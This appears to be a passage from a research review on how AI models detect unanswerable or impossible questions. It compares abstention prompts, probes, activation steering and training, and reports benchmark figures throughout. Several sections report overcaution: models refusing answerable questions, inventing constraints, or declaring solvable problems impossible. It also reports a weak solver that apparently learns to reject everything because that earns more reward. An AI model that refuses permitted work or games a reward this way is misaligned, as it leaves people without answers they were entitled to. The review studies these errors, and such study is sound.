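For Sonnet 4.5 this was a good bargain. On the science pictures it declined about 40 points more of the unanswerable questions and lost one point of accuracy on the rest, which is well within chance. It declined 14 of the 300 answerable questions, and most of those were probably ones it would have got wrong anyway. GPT-5 paid more, losing 6.5 points of accuracy on the same pictures. (Madhusudhan and colleagues put the loss at 1% to 5% for all models, which doesn't match their own results for GPT-5.)

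They conclude that models have signals of uncertainty and suppress them by default. That may be right, but the strong prompt both offers "I Don't Know" as a reply and threatens dire consequences, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

Another of their experiments suggests that the threats aren't necessary. They told Sonnet 4.5 to list what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, without mentioning any penalty. It then declined 62.8% of the unanswerable science questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, both better results than with the stern warning. On the documents, the same instruction led it to decline 82.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 46.4%.

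Adding a second copy of the model as a checker was even worse for answerable questions. The checker was told that approving a wrong answer is worse than abstaining. With the checker, Sonnet 4.5 declined 82.9% of the unanswerable science questions, up from 41.7%, but the published totals imply that it also declined about half of the answerable ones. Its sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.0 with the checker and 1.5 with the stern warning, so the checker mainly made the system more reluctant to answer.

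The type of defect also mattered. With the strong prompt and written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 declined 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence the team had removed, but only 37.6% of those with a contradictory note. Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the difference to a missing page being easier to notice than a contradiction, which leaves the document looking complete.

The label "I Don't Know" may also contribute, because it is an odd way to report a known conflict between two statements. "Cannot solve" had a similar problem in the mechanics tests. Of the defects in MM-AQA, contradictions most resemble an impossible design, so the high abstention rates for missing pages are weak evidence of how a model would treat a beam with a contradictory gauge.

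### Naming the reason in fog and under water

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) compare two wordings of the "I cannot tell" option. They added computer-generated fog to as many as 1,000 ordinary photographs, in eight steps from light haze to a visibility of about 2 m. They asked five small models to identify an object marked with a red box, from four choices and a fifth that read either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know".

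In the table, the first figure in each cell is the abstention rate with the specific wording, and the second is the rate with "I don't know".

| Model | Clear picture | Visibility 31 m | Visibility 7.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1%, 0% | 18%, 3% | 85%, 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 2%, 0% | 23%, 7% | 97%, 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4%, 3% | 22%, 18% | 92%, 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3%, 1% | 26%, 12% | 95%, 88% |
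| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 96%, 48% | 98%, 57% | 100%, 99% |

The wording mattered most for Qwen3-VL-2B. At 7.8 m, where it could identify only 38% of the objects, it abstained on 85% of the questions with the specific wording and 53% with the generic one. In a second experiment that imitated the colours of deep water, its abstention rate with "I don't know" never rose above 30%. Even when the picture was a blank grey rectangle, it chose "I don't know" only 45% of the time and otherwise named an object.

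Fauzan and Surya conclude that this model's awareness of what it can't see depends on having an option that names the reason. Their figures also allow a simpler reading, in which the wording changes only how readily the model abstains. Suppose the model should decline the pictures at 7.8 m and answer those at 62.5 m, where it was 97% accurate. With the specific wording, it declined 85% of the pictures at 7.8 m and 8% of those at 62.5 m. With the generic "I don't know", it declined 53% and 1%. It separated murky pictures from clear ones about equally well with both wordings (*d′* was about 2.4), but the generic wording made it more reluctant to abstain, raising the criterion from 0.2 to 1.1.

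In light fog, a more inviting option therefore leads the model to abstain on questions it would have got right. At 31 m, Qwen3-VL-4B identified 93% of the objects without an extra option, but it abstained on 26% of the questions when offered the specific wording. So on at least 19% of all the questions, it abstained when it would have been right. With "I don't know", the minimum was 5%.

SmolVLM2 identified 85% of the objects in clear pictures when it had to choose an object. When it could also answer that the picture was too unclear, it chose that answer for 96% of the same pictures. In a test with only foggy pictures, it would have looked like the most careful of the five models.

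All five models are small, and the fog is synthetic. No people took the test, so it isn't known at what visibility a person would give up.

### When "no" takes the place of "I cannot tell"

Fauzan and Surya also asked yes/no questions about the same objects, such as whether the thing in the red box was a car. In the densest fog, models without an extra option answered "No" almost every time, even when the right answer was "Yes". Adding "I cannot tell" hardly helped. Every model except SmolVLM2 chose it for at most 1% of these questions, although the same models had chosen it for 93% to 100% of the identification questions in the same fog.

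Models apparently already use "No" to decline. A model that detects no car answers that there isn't one, whether the car is absent or hidden.

A feasibility-only question has the same form. When a model answers that a crate in a photograph can't pass through a doorway, it may have compared their sizes, or it may just have failed to detect a doorway wide enough. In a test where every scene is impossible, like the one with the mattress and the elevator, the answer counts as correct either way. To distinguish the two cases, a test would need feasible scenes in which the crucial detail is hidden, so that "no" is wrong and "I cannot tell" is right.

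## What causes the two errors, and what removes them?

Missed rejections have two causes with good experimental support. A model can encode that an input is faulty without this changing its answer, and training usually rewards answers more than refusals. The causes of false rejections are less certain because few researchers have changed a suspected cause and measured the effect. In the table below, "causal" means that researchers ran such a test, and "correlational" means that the suspected cause and the error were only observed together.

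| Error | Suspected cause | Evidence | Physical items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed rejection | Information about the flaw doesn't reach the answer | Correlational for impossible events, causal for unknowable outcomes | Yes, simulated videos |
| Missed rejection | Training rewards answers over refusals | Causal, but the effect differs between models | Mazes at best |
| False rejection | The model takes a hard problem for an impossible one | Mostly correlational | A few mechanics problems |
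| False rejection | The model invents a conflict | Correlational and weak | No |
| False rejection | The model takes the unusual for the impossible | Indirect | Everyday events described in words |

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Some of the mechanics replies stated the flaw and still reported the problem as "solved", so the information was there in plain words. Researchers can also look for it inside the model. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers. It multiplies the activations *h* by a list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and predicts "impossible" when

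*w* · *h* + *b* > 0.

The researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled items and test it on new ones. A high score means the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, trained probes on nine open vision-language models. They worked mainly with GRASP, a set of 4,096 simulated videos, half of them impossible, from 16 scenes. In one impossible video, a dropped ball stops in mid-air. When asked whether the events were plausible, even the largest models got at most 54% right, while people score about 80%. Yet a probe on the output of InternVL 2.5 78B's vision component, before the language model receives it, classified 85.0% of the videos correctly.

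Probes on the last layer of the language model also beat chance, so some of the information reaches that layer without changing the answer. These probes did worse than those on the vision component in all nine models, even when the prompt stated which events count as implausible. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the language model doesn't extract what the vision component supplies.

That may overrate the vision component. The probes trained on thousands of labelled GRASP videos, while the models had to answer without examples. A probe could learn to recognise the impossible version of a familiar scene from where the ball ends up, without encoding why that is impossible. Although the paper calls the probes linear, they are small neural networks with a hidden layer, so they can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. On the more realistic videos of IntPhys2, every probe performed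 at chance. Either the vision component does not detect those violations, or the team erased the evidence of them by averaging the component's output over the whole video.

Pramono and colleagues have stronger evidence, but it concerns outcomes that are unknowable rather than impossible. TRAPSBench contains 1,404 pairs. In half of them the videos differ, with one version hiding or omitting the decisive moment, and in the other half only the question differs.

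The team trained linear probes on one kind of item and tested them on another. A probe trained to detect hidden collisions from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations also detected videos that stop too early, with an AUC of 0.76. When the team swapped the training and test items, the AUC was 0.88. A probe that only detected a wall would have failed this test, because the second kind of video has no wall. Over all 12 combinations, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, and it changed little on average when the team used only items that the model had answered wrongly. These figures are somewhat too high, because the team used the test results to pick the best of 37 layers for each combination.

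To test whether the information affects behaviour, they altered it using activation steering. They subtracted the average activations on knowable items from the average on unknowable ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate on knowable items from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference on unknowable items cut the rate from 67% to 32%.

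So the direction influences abstention, but both changes make the model worse, and the experiment doesn't show that steering can improve it. With the standard prompt, which doesn't mention abstention, adding the direction raised abstention on knowable items only from 0% to 1%.

Pramono and colleagues argue that the standard prompt blocks a signal already present in the model, and that permission to abstain lets this signal affect the answer. Their results with ordinary prompting partly support this. The table compares the standard prompt with one that tells the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. The last column is calculated from averages over four sets of items, so it is only a rough guide.

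| Model | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 → 83% | 1.5 → 4.2% | 1.6 → 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 → 64% | 0.7 → 1.7% | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35 → 46% | 9.6 → 12.7% | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 → 76% | 2.8 → 25.6% | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28 → 39% | 1.1 → 8.9% | 1.7 → 1.1 |

The two large commercial models became much better at separating answerable items from unanswerable ones, as we would expect if they had the information and needed to be given the option of using it. Two of the three small models became worse at it, and the team studied activations only in the small models. The best evidence from activations therefore comes from different models than the best evidence from behaviour.

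How often a model declines also depends on the kind of flaw in the input. In the chaotic scenes, GPT-5 Pro declined 0.4% of the questions about videos that stopped too early, but 23.8% of the questions with a false premise. A contradiction in the text of a request may therefore be more likely to affect the answer than one in a picture.

### Steering a model towards declining

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered models towards declining when they should, and measured the effect on both the questions a model should decline and those it should answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active when the model rightly declined a question, and for others that were more active when it answered correctly. While the model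 reads the prompt, their method strengthens three features of the first kind and weakens three of the second, making larger changes when the features for declining are already active.

The first four rows of this table are for LLaVA 1.6, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the last is for Qwen3.5-2B.

| Test | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, right |
|---|---|---|
| Question altered so that the picture can't answer it | 33.2 → 50.3% | 37.5 → 31.5% |
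| Question doesn't fit the picture | 78.1 → 84.6% | 76.3 → 75.1% |
| Options don't fit the question | 65.3 → 77.4% | 78.8 → 77.9% |
| Right option missing | 32.3 → 40.9% | 81.1 → 80.4% |
| Mathematics | 71.0 → 88.2% | 71.3 → 69.2% |

Steering improved the first rate and lowered the second in every row. The cost was small except in the first row, where a gain of 17 points cost 6. (The last column doesn't give a false rejection rate, because wrong answers also lower it.)

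A control experiment suggests that steering does more than lower the threshold for declining. The team added a fixed bonus to the "unanswerable" option for every question. On the questions in the first row, accuracy on answerable questions was 31.2% with the bonus, almost the same as with steering, but the model declined only 43.3% of the unanswerable ones, 7 points fewer than with steering.

The result reversed when the right option was missing. With the fixed bonus, the model answered both versions of a question correctly in 37.5% of pairs, compared with 30.2% with steering and 24.6% for the original model. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that models have no single signal for unanswerable questions. Their evidence is causal, but they did not test physical impossibility, and a signal for mismatched pictures might not help with an overloaded beam.

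Models can also refuse more often without getting better at detecting problems. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models pictures with questions that the pictures couldn't answer. Telling the models to refuse any request that "should not be answered", without explaining which requests those were, raised refusals by 18 to 41 points. Further training raised them more, but some replies then refused and attempted an answer as well. Steering had a smaller effect and didn't make the models refuse to describe ordinary pictures.

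### Training that rewards answers

Training for reasoning mostly uses problems that have an answer and, like most tests, gives no credit for declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* provided early evidence that this matters, finding that models trained for reasoning abstained less well than comparable models trained to follow instructions (as described by Li and Gu, 2026, in *AbstentionOPSD*).

Later results are mixed. In TRAPSBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of the unanswerable items with reasoning on and 34% with it off. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 29%, while the version without reasoning declined 38%. All four wrongly declined at most 1.5% of the answerable items. Pramono and colleagues also examined items that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL wrongly answered. In 24% of them, its working contained doubts, but it answered anyway. These comparisons are between finished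 models, which may differ in more than their reasoning.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind PhysVista, tested the cause directly in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* by changing what models trained on. Their UnsolvableQA collection contains solvable and unsolvable mazes, logic puzzles, number games, graph problems and competition mathematics. To make an unsolvable maze, a program blocks a cell that every route passes through, then searches the maze to confirm that no route remains. Such a maze is geometrically impossible, much like the warehouse aisle blocked by pallets, and is the closest thing to a physical item in the collection.

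In the first experiment, models were trained only on solvable problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 15.9% to 39.6% on solvable problems, but its detection of unsolvable ones fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. This is evidence that training only on solvable problems can cause missed rejections. But the effect varies by model, since the same training raised Qwen3-4B's detection from 38.8% to 62.6%.

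Penalizing a model for false rejections, meaning solvable problems it calls unsolvable, made it worse at detecting unsolvable problems when the training data contained none. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B detected 68.8% of unsolvable problems without the penalty and 4.2% with it, apparently because it had learned never to reject a problem.

The full method uses both kinds of problem. A right answer scores 1, as does correctly declaring a problem unsolvable. A wrong answer scores 0, and declaring a solvable problem unsolvable scores −0.5. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results before and after this training. The last two kinds of puzzle were not in the training data.

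| Problems | Solvable, right | Unsolvable, detected |
|---|---|---|
| All seven test sets | 43.4 → 69.4% | 38.8 → 87.5% |
| Easy mazes | 32.7 → 96.5% | 55.6 → 98.9% |
| Hard mazes | 13.3 → 65.8% | 64.5 → 89.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 67.9 → 69.6% | 14.8 → 40.4% |
| Sliding-tile puzzles | 21.6 → 26.4% | 0.0 → 15.8% |
| Zebra logic puzzles | 2.0 → 8.8% | 69.0 → 87.0% |

The results on easy mazes are excellent. A model that solves 96.5% of the open mazes can have falsely rejected at most 3.5% of them, so its *d′* is at least 4.1. The gains on unfamiliar puzzles are much smaller, and the zebra result is hard to interpret because a model that solves under 9% of the solvable puzzles may be calling most of them unsolvable.

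Contradictions in math problems remained hard to detect, perhaps because some appear only after the problem is solved correctly. One problem asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The answer is 5694. The altered version adds a condition on remainders that 5694 doesn't satisfy, so a model has to find 5694 before it can detect the conflict.

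### Training on a single payphone problem

Li and Gu changed Qwen3's behaviour by training it on a single problem. The task is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call, but the problem gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth. They gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence prompt allowing it to abstain, then trained the unprompted model for ten steps to choose words more as the prompted copy did. The training used neither an answer nor a label marking the problem as unanswerable.

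On 744 test items from mathematics, history and science, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. Its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, almost entirely because false abstentions rose from none to 3.2%. With the two-sentence prompt alone, the original model declined 74.8% of the unanswerable questions, with 0.6% false abstentions.

As a control, the team put the missing sentence, which states the rate, back into the payphone problem and trained the model in the same way. The model's abstention rate stayed at 45.8%, so the effect came from omitting that sentence rather than from the problem's subject or the extra training.

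Most of the change came from how the model acted on its own working. In nearly four fifths of the unanswerable cases, the original model's working explicitly identified a gap or inconsistency, but the model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. After training, that rate was 4.5%. A linear probe trained on the original model separated answerable from unanswerable items about equally well before and after training, with average AUCs of 0.957 and 0.955.

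The replies fit the same explanation. Their *d′* was about 2.9 both before and after training, although the value before training depends on the correction for a rate of zero. Training appears to have lowered the threshold for abstaining without improving detection. A lower threshold helps a model that already recognises most gaps, but it wouldn't help one that can't tell whether a beam will collapse. The test items are written questions, and most lack a premise, so they are closer to undeterminable than to impossible.

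### Hard problems that look impossible

The rewards that teach a model to reject unsolvable problems can also teach a weak solver to reject too much. Suppose a problem is unsolvable with probability *p*, and the model would solve it with probability *ε* if it has a solution. Under the scoring of Peng and colleagues, an attempt earns (1 − *p*)*ε* on average. Declaring the problem unsolvable earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the score for a false rejection. An attempt therefore pays when

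*p* < (*ε* − *ρ*)/(1 + *ε* − *ρ*).

For a weak solver with *ε* = 0.1, the threshold is 9% if false rejections carry no penalty and 37.5% if they lose half a point. About 45% of the training problems were unsolvable, so a weak solver that couldn't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones would score highest by rejecting everything. For a strong solver with *ε* = 0.95, the threshold is 59% with the half-point penalty, so attempting everything would score higher. Two models with the same evidence about solvability could therefore learn opposite habits because one is worse at solving.

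Qwen3-1.7B may be an example. After the full training, it answered "unsolvable" on 95.2% of the blocked easy mazes but solved none of the open ones. It may have learned to detect blocked routes, or it may have learned to answer "unsolvable" to any maze because that answer earned the most reward.

Peng and colleagues give models a third reply, "beyond my capabilities", so that they don't have to call a problem impossible when it is only too hard for them. Training rewards this reply when the model's success rate on the problem is below a target and penalizes it when the rate is above. The trained Qwen3-4B solved only 41.1% of the solvable problems about finding a closed route through a graph. It used the third reply on 27% of all the items in that set, which accounts for most of its failures there.

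Preference problems provide more evidence of this confusion. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests models on matching two groups, such as workers and employers, whose members rank one another and may rank some equally. Under the strictest rule, a matching is invalid if a worker and an employer who aren't matched to each other both consider the other at least as good as their present partner. If two workers and two employers are all indifferent, any such pair breaks the rule, so no valid matching exists. If nobody has ties, a valid matching always exists. A standard algorithm can quickly determine whether one exists in any given case.

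With 30 participants, letting models return no solution helped them detect impossible cases, but it also made them declare solvable ones impossible. GPT-5.2 identified impossible cases well with 10 participants but lost that advantage with 30.

The tendency to return the empty answer was hard to correct. When a proposed matching broke the rule, the team told the model which pair was at fault and let it try again, up to twice. This barely helped GPT-5.2 or gpt-oss-120b, because their first answer was often that no matching existed, which left no faulty pair to point out. Letting models write programs helped with small cases, but with 50 participants the matching programs often ran out of time. Some that finished reported solvable cases as impossible because their search had found no solution, the same error the planner made after a thousand failed manoeuvres.

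Models tended to make the opposite error when they only had to choose a valid matching from a list. They never chose "none of the above" when the list contained a valid matching, but they chose it too rarely when none was valid. Having to construct a solution seems to make models more likely to say that none exists.

This is causal evidence that offering an empty answer can produce false rejections, but the evidence that difficulty produces them is correlational. Accuracy is lower on larger problems, but these also have longer prompts, and the accuracy figures count invalid matchings together with false rejections. Among physical items, the clearest cases are gpt-oss-120b's refusals to do the calculations for mechanics problems by hand.

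### Invented conflicts

A model can also reject a feasible request because it adds a condition nobody stated. If it assumes the sofa crate must stay upright, the 90 cm doorway looks too narrow.

*Reasoning* (Li, 2025) reports that two language models, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1, invented constraints when given puzzles of 2,048 binary digits. The solver goes through the digits in order, and at each 1 may flip a running value between 0 and 1 or leave it alone. The value must match about 20 checkpoints along the way. Li builds every puzzle from a valid solution, so all are solvable. The models solved none. They refused 37% to 42% of the time and invented constraints 18% to 22% of the time.

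These figures don't show that the invented constraints led to rejections. The refusals are better evidence for the previous cause, because the puzzle looks enormous but is easy. The value can change between two checkpoints whenever the digits between them include at least one 1, so a single pass through the digits is enough to solve the puzzle. This contradicts Li's claim that it is NP-hard and that the design of language models makes it unsolvable for them.

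Hosseini and colleagues found another kind of invented defect. They gave models a partial list of a person's preferences and asked which of two options the person preferred, when the list didn't connect the two. The right reply was that there wasn't enough information to tell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes rejected the list as wrongly specified, although it was only incomplete.

Both results are observations that don't test the cause, and neither involves physical items. To test the cause, researchers could state in half of the sofa requests that the movers may tip the crate. If the models falsely rejected fewer of those requests than of the others, that would show they had been assuming that the movers may not tip it.

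### The unusual and the impossible

A language model that relied on how likely a description sounds might judge improbable events impossible, as preschool children do. Hu and colleagues compared people's judgments of event descriptions with the probabilities that language models assign to those descriptions. The probabilities broadly separated improbable, impossible and inconceivable events and tracked people's ratings of how likely the events were.

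The parking-ticket sentences of Michaelov and colleagues are harder. The models often gave a higher probability to a car being given a parking ticket by a brake, which is impossible, than by an explorer, which is only unlikely. A model that treated low probability as a sign of impossibility could therefore make both errors at once, accepting the impossible sentence and rejecting the possible one.

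That remains a conjecture about behaviour, because the probability a model assigns to a description may not match its answer when asked whether the event is possible. A model asked whether a brake can write a ticket may well say no. The evidence is also correlational and limited to short descriptions of everyday events. To test the cause, researchers could ask for the same delivery through the 90 cm doorway with ordinary movers and with movers on stilts. The crate fits through the doorway in both cases, so if models rejected the second request more often, its oddness would be the reason.

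### Which interventions lower both errors

Training on matched feasible and impossible items has the best record. PhyDetEx's training on videos is the clearest success on physical items because it lowered both error rates. The training on mazes and puzzles raised both detection of impossible problems and accuracy on solvable ones. Those two figures aren't enough to calculate the change in false rejections, but few can have remained on easy mazes. The right mix of examples is essential, since models collapsed after training on only one kind of item.

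Setting the threshold more carefully can remove some missed rejections while losing almost no right answers. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trained a linear probe to recognise unanswerable questions about pictures from the scores that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives to each possible first word of its reply. When the probe's score for answerability falls below a threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang set the threshold on separate questions by limiting how many right answers the system could replace.

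| Threshold | Unanswerable, declined | Right answers lost, out of 5,626 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 54.6% | – |
| Lose none of the calibration answers | 61.9% | 0 |
| Lose at most 0.5% of the calibration questions | 74.1% | 8 |
| The probe's default | 92.2% | 298 |

The 0.5% limit achieved about half the default's gain with under 3% of its losses. Neither careful setting lost a right answer on a further 912 answerable questions about new images. The probe is the same at every setting, so it gets no better at detecting unanswerable questions. Zhang avoids most of the losses by stopping before false rejections start to mount.

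The effects of prompts vary more. Permission to abstain greatly improved discrimination in the large models on TRAPSBench but caused a few more false abstentions. In the mechanics tests, the "flawed" field helped Claude Opus 5 without a downside, but Opus 4.8 solved fewer feasible problems with it. With Gemma 4 E4B, permission to abstain mostly replaced missed rejections with false ones.

Training on the payphone problem also trades one error for the other, though favorably, and so does the probe at its default threshold. Steering increases refusals but loses some accuracy on answerable questions. Ordinary fine-tuning in the TRAVL study had the worst tradeoff, because it added many false rejections without improving sensitivity.
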